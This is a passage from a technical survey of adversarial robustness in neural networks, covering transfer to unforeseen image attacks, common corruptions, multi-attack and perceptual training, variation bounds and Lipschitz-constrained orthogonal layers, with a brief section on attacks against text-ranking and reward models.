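A model that averages 30% accuracy over the six sizes scores 50 against ℓ∞ but 40 against Fog, because training on the attack itself gives higher accuracy for Fog than for ℓ∞. The overall score is the mean over six attacks (ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor). It leaves out ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because designers commonly train on those.

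Testing at several distortion sizes prevents a misleading result. One ℓ2-trained model seemed to resist the Elastic attack when the warps were small, but tests with large warps showed that its robustness had not transferred.

### How training harder can backfire

The table shows some of the results, with radii on a pixel scale of 0 to 255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score, unforeseen attacks |
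|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, radius 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Raising the ℓ∞ radius from 4 to 32 lifts the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowers the mean score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would not reveal this drop. Lower clean accuracy probably accounts for some of it, but not all, since the ℓ2 model with radius 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy and still scores 50.5.

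The pattern also appears beyond norm-ball attacks. When Kang and colleagues trained against the Elastic attack and raised its size from 2 to 8, the Elastic score rose from 68 to 91 while the ℓ∞ score fell from 37 to 31.

Attack training nevertheless helps on unseen attacks. Every attack-trained model in the table scores more than twice as high as the ordinary one, and ℓ2 training improved scores on every unforeseen attack except Fog. The best mean, 50.7, is far below the scores of over 80 that models reach on the attack they were trained for. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the ℓ2 training raised the mean only to 50.9.

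Geometry explains part of the advantage of ℓ2 training. The images have 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 ball of radius r contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√150,528, or r/388. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2,400 therefore contains every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 6.2, which covers three of the six ℓ∞ sizes in the test. But an ℓ∞ ball of radius 32 contains no ℓ2 ball of radius greater than 32, because an ℓ2 attack can put its whole change into one pixel value. The smallest ℓ2 attack in the test has size 150. In Dai and colleagues' terms, ℓ2 training makes the weaker ℓ∞ attacks foreseen, but ℓ∞ training leaves every ℓ2 attack in the test at least partly unforeseen.

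### Eighteen new attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced most of the benchmark in an expanded version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They added eighteen new attacks and chose eight core attacks for the main test, which now uses all thousand ImageNet classes. They kept JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor in the core but dropped Fog, the one attack that ℓ2 training had not helped with. The new score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at a medium strength.

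On this measure, a ResNet-50 scores 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after ℓ∞ training with radius 8/255, and 13.9% after ℓ2 training with radius 5 (here on a pixel scale of 0 to 1). Raising the ℓ∞ radius from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the score from 7.9% to 10.0%. The earlier reversal appeared only at radii above 8, so it is consistent with this increase.

Kaufmann and colleagues again recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but their results for individual attacks weaken that advice. Under the JPEG attack, the ℓ2 model has 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞ model has 6.9%. Across the other seven attacks, their average accuracies are 10.2% and 10.4%, so the ℓ2 model's overall advantage comes entirely from JPEG.

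The new version also shows that a model can resist unforeseen attacks without resisting the standard one. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network with extensive pre-training, has 0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 4/255 but 19.2% on the core attacks, more than either attack-trained ResNet-50. These networks differ in size and pre-training as well as training method. Among first-generation ConvNeXt networks of similar size, accuracy on the core attacks is 9.7% with ordinary training and 22.3% with ℓ∞ training. Attack training and better networks both help, although the best model in the comparison classifies fewer than three in ten attacked images correctly.

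### The dispute over common corruptions

Ordinary fog and blur aren't optimised against the model. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption test set, correlates with accuracy under random versions of their attacks. The optimised versions behave more like norm-ball attacks. Success on ImageNet-UA therefore doesn't show whether training against an attack helps with common corruptions. Two groups have reached opposite conclusions on this question.

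Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested published ImageNet models that other groups had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 29.1% for the attack-trained version. For the larger ResNet-152, it was 45.0% and 35.0%. Fog and low contrast account for about half of the loss in each network. In ResNet-152, attack training lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on low contrast. Both attack-trained models did better than the ordinary ones on pixelated images.

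Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead trained models at many radii and kept the one that did best on corrupted images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, ordinary training gives 74.6%. Training with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 1/255 gives 82.7%, and ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.1 give 83.4%. The table shows accuracy (%) at several ℓ2 radii:

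| Corruption | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Low contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Performance on fog and low contrast gets worse at every radius, so the groups agree on these two corruptions. The higher average comes from large gains on other corruptions, especially noise.

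### Why the two groups disagree

Whether robustness carries over depends most on the attack radius used in training. With the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Kireev and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly below ordinary training. They attribute the decline at large radii to the loss of clean accuracy, and the figures from Rusak and colleagues are consistent with that explanation. Rusak and colleagues' attack-trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network. This 14.7-point gap is larger than the 10.1-point gap on corrupted images.

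The dataset matters nearly as much. On ImageNet-100, even with the best ℓ2 radius, Kireev and colleagues raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, compared with a gain of 8.8 points on CIFAR-10. So for larger photographs, one group found serious harm from published models, while the other found almost no benefit from tuned ones. Neither group tuned the radius on the full ImageNet. The choice of norm has little effect here, as tuned ℓ2 training beat tuned ℓ∞ training by only 0.7 points on each dataset.

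Tuning the radius also uses information that a designer lacks when the shift is unknown. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius by its results on the test corruptions. When they repeated the choice with four other corruptions, they got the same radius in all but one case, and in that case the final accuracy didn't change. But those four corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) resemble the ones in the test. The best ℓ2 radius was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, so a designer who expected the wrong corruption could choose a radius ten times too large or too small.

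Accuracy may suffer in fog and low contrast because both shrink the differences between pixels that distinguish one object from another. If the contrast of the four-pixel ship image falls to 30%, all its pixels lie within 0.09 of one another and the margin drops from 0.3 to 0.09. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can reverse differences that small, so training against such an attacker discourages the model from relying on them. The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

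The drop in accuracy on fog is avoidable, at least on CIFAR-10. A variant called AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together but keeps separate normalisation layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images after training. Kireev and colleagues measured 88.2% accuracy on fog with AdvProp, almost the same as with ordinary training, and 82.9% on average. Accuracy on low-contrast images still fell from 76.4% to 68.6%.

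### Architecture and pre-training

Most of these comparisons involve a few networks trained from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tunes 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets with two training losses and three schedules, for 1,440 combinations in all. Training always used ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255, while the tests used clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and eleven common corruptions.

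The best combination averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and types of test, compared with 53% for the best small network. It was a large convolutional network, pre-trained in the ordinary way on a large labelled dataset, and it used a loss called TRADES. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss for any difference between predictions on clean and attacked copies of an input. Networks with adversarial pre-training did best when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer. After 50 passes through the data, the best of them ranked ninth.

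*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also measures how closely model rankings agree across types of test, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average correlation was 0.85 among large networks, 0.68 among medium ones and 0.61 among small ones. A good result against the training attack is therefore a better sign of good results elsewhere for a large network than for a smaller one. Higher agreement doesn't imply higher accuracy, however, since convolutional networks did best on each of the six datasets but had a lower correlation (0.74) than networks that mix convolution with attention (0.87).

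These results are limited evidence about transfer. All the models had attack training, so the benchmark can't show how much that training contributed. The training images also had random changes in brightness and contrast, which are both among the test corruptions, so some of the "unseen" disturbances were partly familiar.

### Inserted text

The same problem arises outside vision. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies language models that assign scores to texts. Some find or rank passages for a search query. Others, called reward models, grade a chatbot's answers during its training. Failure is easy to define for these models. For example, an attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage outrank a relevant one.

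Some attacks edit the existing text by misspelling words, swapping them for plausible alternatives, or replacing word fragments chosen using the model's gradients. Others insert new material, such as an unrelated sentence or a copy of the search query. Tamber and colleagues trained models against several of these attacks separately, and against PGD perturbations of the vectors that represent words. Training on word substitutions or PGD did not reliably protect against inserted content. Combining the training methods gave stronger protection than any single one.

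An insertion lengthens the text and shifts every later word, so it isn't a small displacement of the original word vectors. Modestly increasing the PGD radius would not extend the attack model to cover insertions.

Robustness may appear to carry over to a new attack only because that attack was too weak. The editing attacks had up to 512 rounds, with 256 candidate texts in each, and Tamber and colleagues found that models could look misleadingly robust when attacks used fewer rounds or candidates.

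### What decides transfer

Robustness carries over most reliably when the set of perturbations used in training contains the new ones, as when a large ℓ2 ball contains a smaller ℓ∞ ball. It can also extend to perturbations well outside that set. Kireev and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 47.1% to 83.4%, although typical corruptions in their test were about ten times as large as that radius.

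The √d factor that Fawzi and colleagues derived may explain this. If the class boundary is fairly flat, a small increase in the distance to it in the worst-case direction can mean an increase about 55 times as large under random noise on CIFAR-10 images. The factor doesn't apply to fog, which is a structured change.

Training on random noise can transfer less well, even to weaker noise of the same kind. Kireev and colleagues trained a network on images that all had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its loss was lowest near that noise level and higher with either less or more noise. Nearly all such noise has about the same length, so training controlled the average loss at that distance from the image but not closer to it. Adversarial training searches the whole ball of perturbations around the image, and its models didn't show this problem. Leaving half of the training images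 clean reduced the problem for the noise-trained network and raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Distance from the original image is a poor measure of shifts that change what objects look like. A painting of a dog, for example, differs from a photograph of one by more than a small perturbation. Training on small perturbations made no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery and sculptures of familiar objects. Ordinary training and tuned ℓ2 training both gave 33.2% accuracy on the classes that Kireev and colleagues tested.

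## Can the attack model be made broad enough?

When a model trained against one attack fails against another, the designer can train it against both. The attack model then becomes a union of perturbation sets, which can include sets of warped or recoloured images as well as norm balls. A broad enough union might contain most of the shifts that occur in use.

### Training on a union of norm balls

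Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compare three ways to train on a union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, each with its own radius:

- "Worst of all" runs a separate PGD search in each ball and trains on the result with the highest loss.
- "Average" trains on the results of all the searches.
- Multi steepest descent runs a single search. In each round it tries one step suited to each norm, projects each trial back into its own ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore start in one ball and finish in another.

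The first two methods can favour different models, even with a perfect search. An attack of radius ε lowers a linear model's score by ε times the dual norm of its weights. Suppose the union contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 and an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.15:

| Weights | Loss of score, ℓ∞ attack | Loss of score, ℓ1 attack | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
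| (5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The pair (5, 0) is better on average, but (3, 4) is better in the worst case. Neither is better against both attacks, so the designer has to give up some robustness to one of them.

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the first two methods in 2019 and, according to Maini and colleagues, found that ℓ∞ attacks interfered with robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. Maini and colleagues add that models trained with these methods often resist some attacks well but fail against others, and that the balance varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% accuracy under the worst of the three attacks, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method.

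### Choosing among many attacks

Running a separate search for every attack makes training compute grow in proportion to the number of attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) work with 21 attacks: three norm balls, one attack based on human perception, and 17 "semantic" attacks such as fog, blur and wood-grain patterns.

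They first took a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, trained it briefly on one further attack at a time, and measured the change in accuracy under the others. Training on norm-ball attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-ball attacks. Training on the Pixel attack lowered accuracy under that same attack. In total, the losses slightly exceeded the gains.

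Their remedy treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each training step uses one attack. An attack's reward is higher if its own loss has been falling and if the losses under other attacks fell while it was in use. Its score also includes a bonus of √(2 log N / n), where N is the total number of choices made and n is the number of times that attack was chosen, so that rarely used attacks still get chosen. The program then picks the next attack at random, favoring those with higher scores.

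| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Weighted average under attack, CIFAR-10 (%) | Mean time over three datasets (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90 | 33.51 | 0 |
| One random attack per step | 84.62 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
| Bandit | 85.26 | 51.79 | 2,408 |
| All attacks, averaged | 84.56 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, with conflicting updates adjusted | 84.44 | 52.07 | 47,824 |

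The bandit takes about a twentieth of the time needed to run every attack at every step. But choosing attacks at random is just as fast, and the bandit beats it by only 0.38 points under attack on CIFAR-10, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On house numbers (SVHN), the bandit leads by 1.85 points. Wang and colleagues found that adding more attack types to training steadily raised overall average accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under norm-ball attacks. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks also slightly lowered accuracy under a group of three other attacks that training did not yet include.

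### One network for many attack strengths

A designer may know the type of attack but not its strength. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks for attack radii from 0 to 8/255, and each usually did best at its own radius. They then built a single network that takes the radius ε as an extra input. A small added module converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features:

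new features = (1 + Γ(ε)) · old features + B(ε).

During training, each attack has a randomly drawn radius, which the network also receives. The module adds 4.6% to the number of weights. Some CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Attack radius in the test | Separate network for that radius | Single network, given the true radius | Single network, always given 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 93.85 | 87.44 |
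| 2/255 | 79.28 | 80.49 | 79.58 |
| 4/255 | 65.51 | 66.36 | 69.80 |
| 8/255 | 43.10 | 45.16 | 45.16 |

The network still needs someone to supply the radius, and Hou and Liu leave estimating it to future work. If the supplied radius is 0 but the attack has strength 8/255, accuracy is only 11.68%. A designer who doesn't know the strength can always supply 8/255, but this lowers accuracy on clean images by about six points. On a harder task, using a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 21.82% at radius 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that radius. In all these image tests, only the strength of the attack is uncertain.

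### A learned measure of visible change

A list of attacks includes only those its author thought of. In 2020, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed replacing the list with the set of all images that look nearly the same as the original. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, measures visible difference with LPIPS, a learned distance that compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. During training, the method searches for the most damaging image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. A slight warp or change of hue can alter many pixel values while hardly changing how the image looks, so this set can include some of the images produced by many different attacks.

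The 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues reports results for this method on CIFAR-10. The attacks include StAdv, which warps an image by shifting its pixels, and ReColor, which changes its colours. With a perceptual radius of 1, accuracy was 28.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, 33.3% under ℓ2 attacks, 64.5% under StAdv and 67.5% under ReColor. It was 27.8% under the worst of the four for each image. Halving the radius cut this worst-case accuracy to 2.1% but raised accuracy on clean images by 15 points, from 71.6% to 86.6%.

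Laidlaw and colleagues presented these as unseen attacks. Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual set contains much of the others, so those parts count as foreseen under their definition.

A broad set is also hard to search thoroughly. A strong perceptual attack of radius 0.5 reduced the accuracy of the network trained at radius 1 to 9.8%, although its perturbations were half the size that training nominally allowed.

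Some disturbances fall outside the perceptual set because they are easy to see. Thick fog greatly changes how a photograph looks, but a person can still recognise a ship in it. A radius large enough to include fog may also include images that show a different object.

### A bound on the cost of a wrong guess

If the actual attack goes beyond the assumed one, how much worse can the loss be? Dai and colleagues answer this by splitting a network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. They define the variation of h over an attack model N as

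V(h, N) = average over inputs x of [ max over x₁ and x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ],

where N(x) is the set of altered versions of x. Let S be the assumed attack model and T a larger, actual one that contains it. If σ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g, and ρ is one for the loss, then

worst-case loss over T − worst-case loss over S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

The proof is short:

1. For each input, take the version in S with the highest loss and the version in T with the highest loss. Both belong to T, because T contains S.
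2. Their features therefore differ by at most the maximum in the definition of V.
3. The classifier and the loss can multiply this difference by at most σ and ρ. Averaging over the inputs gives the bound.

The four-pixel ship image shows how loose the bound can be. Let h produce the two scores directly, so that σ = 1, and let S and T be ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.05 and 0.1. Two images in T can differ by 0.2 in every pixel, which changes each score by up to 0.4, so the variation is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Cross-entropy has ρ = √2 here, so the bound is 0.8. The actual worst-case loss rises only from 0.64 to 0.74.

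The bound depends on the variation over T, which the designer doesn't know. To estimate it from S, Dai and colleagues need an expansion function, which is an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the designer might use. Reducing the variation over the assumed attack S then also reduces the bound for the actual attack T.

An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the clean image, every extractor has zero variation over S, however sensitive it is to the perturbations in T. Rajput's coverage theorem describes the same kind of gap, where a penalty that misses a noise direction leaves the model sensitive to it. For linear extractors and norm balls, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists if the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value has a fixed limit. The limit stops an extractor from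 being far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

For deep networks, the relationship between variation under the assumed attack and variation under the actual one has been measured but not proved. The two were plotted against each other for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks per training attack, and a line was drawn through the origin with the smallest slope that kept it above all the points. The slope was 1.72 when the ℓ∞ radius doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. It was 16.12 when the assumed attack was an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the actual one added an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Low variation under that ℓ2 attack is therefore weak evidence of low variation under the larger set, and another network could lie above the line.

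A limit on the Lipschitz constant L of h makes the expansion function unnecessary. If no perturbation in T is longer than ε, any two altered versions of an input are at most 2ε apart, so V(h, T) ≤ 2Lε. This holds for any mixture of perturbation types up to that length. In the ship example, L = √2 and the longest perturbation in T has an ℓ2 length of 0.2, so the upper bound on V(h, T) is also 0.57.

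### Penalising the variation

Dai and colleagues add the variation over S to adversarial training as a penalty with weight λ. A PGD search moves two altered copies of each image around inside S to push the network's outputs as far apart as possible, and training then brings those outputs closer together. Some results with ResNet-18, in per cent:

| Dataset and training attack | Penalty | Clean images | Training attack | Training attack or StAdv | Worst of all attacks |
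|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | No | 88.49 | 66.65 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Yes | 85.21 | 67.38 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | No | 82.83 | 47.47 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.91 | 48.84 | 18.62 | 12.59 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | No | 80.56 | 49.63 | 34.27 | 25.68 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | Yes | 78.01 | 50.80 | 42.37 | 31.82 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column combines the training attack with StAdv, ReColor and larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The penalty hardly changes accuracy under the training attack, so a designer who tested only with that attack would see clean accuracy fall and almost no benefit.

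The penalty also improves perceptual adversarial training. At a perceptual radius of 0.5, it raised accuracy under the worst of four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 38.8% to 31.4%. At radius 1, it raised accuracy under the worst of the four attacks only from 27.8% to 28.8%, but raised accuracy under the strong perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

The method combines the two strategies, but it penalizes sensitivity instead of imposing a stability constraint, so low measured variation doesn't certify anything.

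### Attacks that arrive after deployment

A designer can also widen the attack model later, when someone publishes a new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, start with a network trained against one attack and fine-tune it as others appear. Their theory extends the variation bound to attacks that don't contain one another. Apart from a sampling term, the gap between the losses under two attacks is at most the loss's Lipschitz constant times

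the average farthest output movement under the first attack + the average farthest output movement under the second.

Training therefore penalises the largest distance between the output for a clean image and the output for an attacked copy. This reduces the part of the bound due to the known attack, but the theorem does not limit the part due to an unknown attack.

On ImageNette, they trained a network against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 and tested it before any fine-tuning. Accuracy in per cent:

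| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.22 | 89.76 |
| ℓ2, radius 1 | 83.95 | 84.41 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 7.67 | 25.22 |
| StAdv | 10.65 | 28.23 |
| ReColor | 49.22 | 54.70 |
| Average of the four attacks | 37.87 | 48.14 |
| Worst of the four for each image | 3.16 | 18.01 |

The penalty lowers accuracy on clean images by half a point and raises it against all three unseen attacks. The effect is larger on CIFAR-10, where a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks with the penalty reached 31.27% under the worst of the four attacks, slightly more than the 30.39% from training on the average of all four. On the other datasets, training on all four did better than the penalty. It reached 47.90% on ImageNette, compared with the 18.01% in the table, and about 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 4%.

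Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo earlier protection. When the 2025 team fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on StAdv alone, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, it fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Mixing the earlier attacks back into fine-tuning also helps. A network adapted to all four attacks using both this mixing and the penalty reached 34.92% accuracy under the worst of them, after 27 hours of training in total. Worst-of-all training from scratch reached 37.44% but took 61 hours.

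Adaptation loses more robustness on ImageNette, where the same comparison is 42.62% against 55.31%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally didn't improve fine-tuning. Even where adaptation works well, the system lacks the new protection until someone has identified the attack and retrained the network.

### Outside the enlarged set

Adding an attack to training can weaken the model against attacks that are still missing. The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues includes networks trained on ℓ2 attacks alone and others trained on the worst of ℓ2 and StAdv. Neither group trained on ℓ∞ or ReColor attacks:

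| Dataset | ℓ∞ accuracy, ℓ2 training (%) | ℓ∞ accuracy, ℓ2 and StAdv training (%) | ReColor accuracy, ℓ2 training (%) | ReColor accuracy, ℓ2 and StAdv training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.41 | 11.21 | 44.94 | 43.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.28 | 7.58 | 22.46 | 17.76 |
| ImageNette | 7.67 | 4.94 | 49.22 | 27.61 |

On every dataset, accuracy under StAdv rose greatly (from 2.08% to 57.21% on CIFAR-10), but accuracy under both missing attacks fell. Widening the set therefore doesn't necessarily make the model safer against attacks outside it.

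Training on some attacks gives almost no protection against others. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on the Snow attack kept 92.02% accuracy under snow but 0.05% under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2-trained network transferred much better, with 24.59% accuracy under snow. This matches the asymmetry Wang and colleagues found and suggests starting from a norm ball and adding semantic attacks later.

The 2025 team also tested networks trained against a single attack on CIFAR-10, using twelve attacks: the four above and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks averaged 48.66% accuracy over the twelve, but only 1.31% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The penalty that most improved this worst-case accuracy used random noise instead of a search, so it wasn't aimed at any particular attack. It raised the average to 51.63%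 but the worst-case accuracy to only 8.36%, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ training attack fell from 50.98% to 40.59%.

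## How is a limit on sensitivity built into a network, and what does it cost?

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product grows quickly with depth. If each of ten layers can double a perturbation's length, the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The true constant can be much smaller than the product of the layers' constants, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product over ten layers is 1,024. But each pair of layers leaves the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For a ship image with a margin of 2.1, the certified radius is 1.48 with the true constant and 0.0015 with the product. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) notes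 that computing a network's true constant is NP-hard, so designers usually have to rely on the product.

Dividing every layer by 2 brings the product down to 1 but shrinks the margin by the same factor, so the certified radius stays at 0.0015. Closing the gap between the product and the true constant requires layers that don't shrink some directions while stretching others. An orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I) does neither, because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. For a chain of orthogonal matrices, the product and the true constant are both 1.

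### Penalties

Parseval regularisation, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty alone is a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step changes every singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

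During training, each update to reduce the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps. The matrices therefore end up only approximately orthogonal, and the small errors multiply across layers. If ten layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, the product is 1.63. A designer can still certify the network by proving a bound for each trained layer and multiplying the bounds, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the product will be small.

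A 2021 method called CLIP, unrelated to the image-and-text model of the same name, penalises the sensitivity of the whole network rather than of each layer. It searches for pairs of inputs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs, and adds the largest ratio it finds to the loss. This avoids the overestimate that comes from multiplying the layers' separate bounds, but the largest ratio found may be below the true maximum, so it can't be used to certify robustness.

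### Layers that cannot exceed the limit

In a parameterisation, training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into the weight matrix W that the layer uses. The formula produces a matrix with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every θ, so ordinary gradient descent can't exceed the limit.

One such formula uses the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …:

1. Subtract the transpose: A = θ − θᵀ. The result is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
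2. Set W = exp(A).
3. The transpose of W is exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), so WᵀW = exp(−A) · exp(A) = I, and W is orthogonal.

For example, let θ have rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.5). Then A has rows (0, −0.6) and (0.6, 0), and W is a rotation by 0.6 radians, with rows (0.825, −0.565) and (0.565, 0.825). W sends the vector (1, 0) to (0.825, 0.565), which also has length 1.

If a program cuts the series short, the resulting matrix loses this property. Stopping at A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 1.6%, and ten such layers together stretch it by 17%. A certificate must account for this error.

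After training, the program can compute W once and store it, so a fully connected layer takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. Convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across the whole image, are harder. Brau and colleagues describe a version of the exponential for convolutions that evaluates the series again for every input. Other methods convert the image to frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and constrain those matrices. These methods must convert to frequencies and back at every layer.

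### Training without leaving the orthogonal matrices

A third family drops the formula and changes the training algorithm. The weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the update is

W ← W · exp(−α · ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)),

where α is the step size. The matrix inside the exponential is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product.

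Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, G is zero except for a 1 in the top right corner, and α = 0.1. An ordinary step, W − αG, raises the Lipschitz constant of W from 1 to 1.05. The orthogonal update instead rotates W by 0.05 radians, which keeps the constant at 1.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to train networks with up to two billion weights. Computing the matrix exponential exactly at every step would take too long, so the program uses the first few terms of its series, which are usually enough because the steps are small. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

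No known version of this update works directly on convolution filters. Hu and colleagues proved that if a filter acts on one channel at a time, wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all distances, it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its internal channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 85.0%, compared with 62.2% without the shifts and 79.0% when every channel is shifted.

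The three approaches support certificates to different degrees:

| Approach | Does each layer's constant stay at or below 1? | What a certificate requires besides the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Only approximately | A proven bound on every trained layer |
| Parameterisation | Yes, for every value of θ | A bound on any error from shortened calculations |
| Orthogonal updates | Yes, apart from small numerical errors | A final correction of the matrices and a check on rounding |

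The check on rounding matters for LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers to save time. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

### Rewarding the margin

A network with a constant of 1 can still give every image a margin near zero, and its certificates are then correct but useless. The training loss therefore has to reward large margins. Brau and colleagues give a common choice, which subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t before applying cross-entropy. With two classes and a margin M, negative for a wrong answer, the loss is

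t · log(1 + exp(−(M − m)/t)).

The slope of this function measures how hard training pushes to enlarge each margin:

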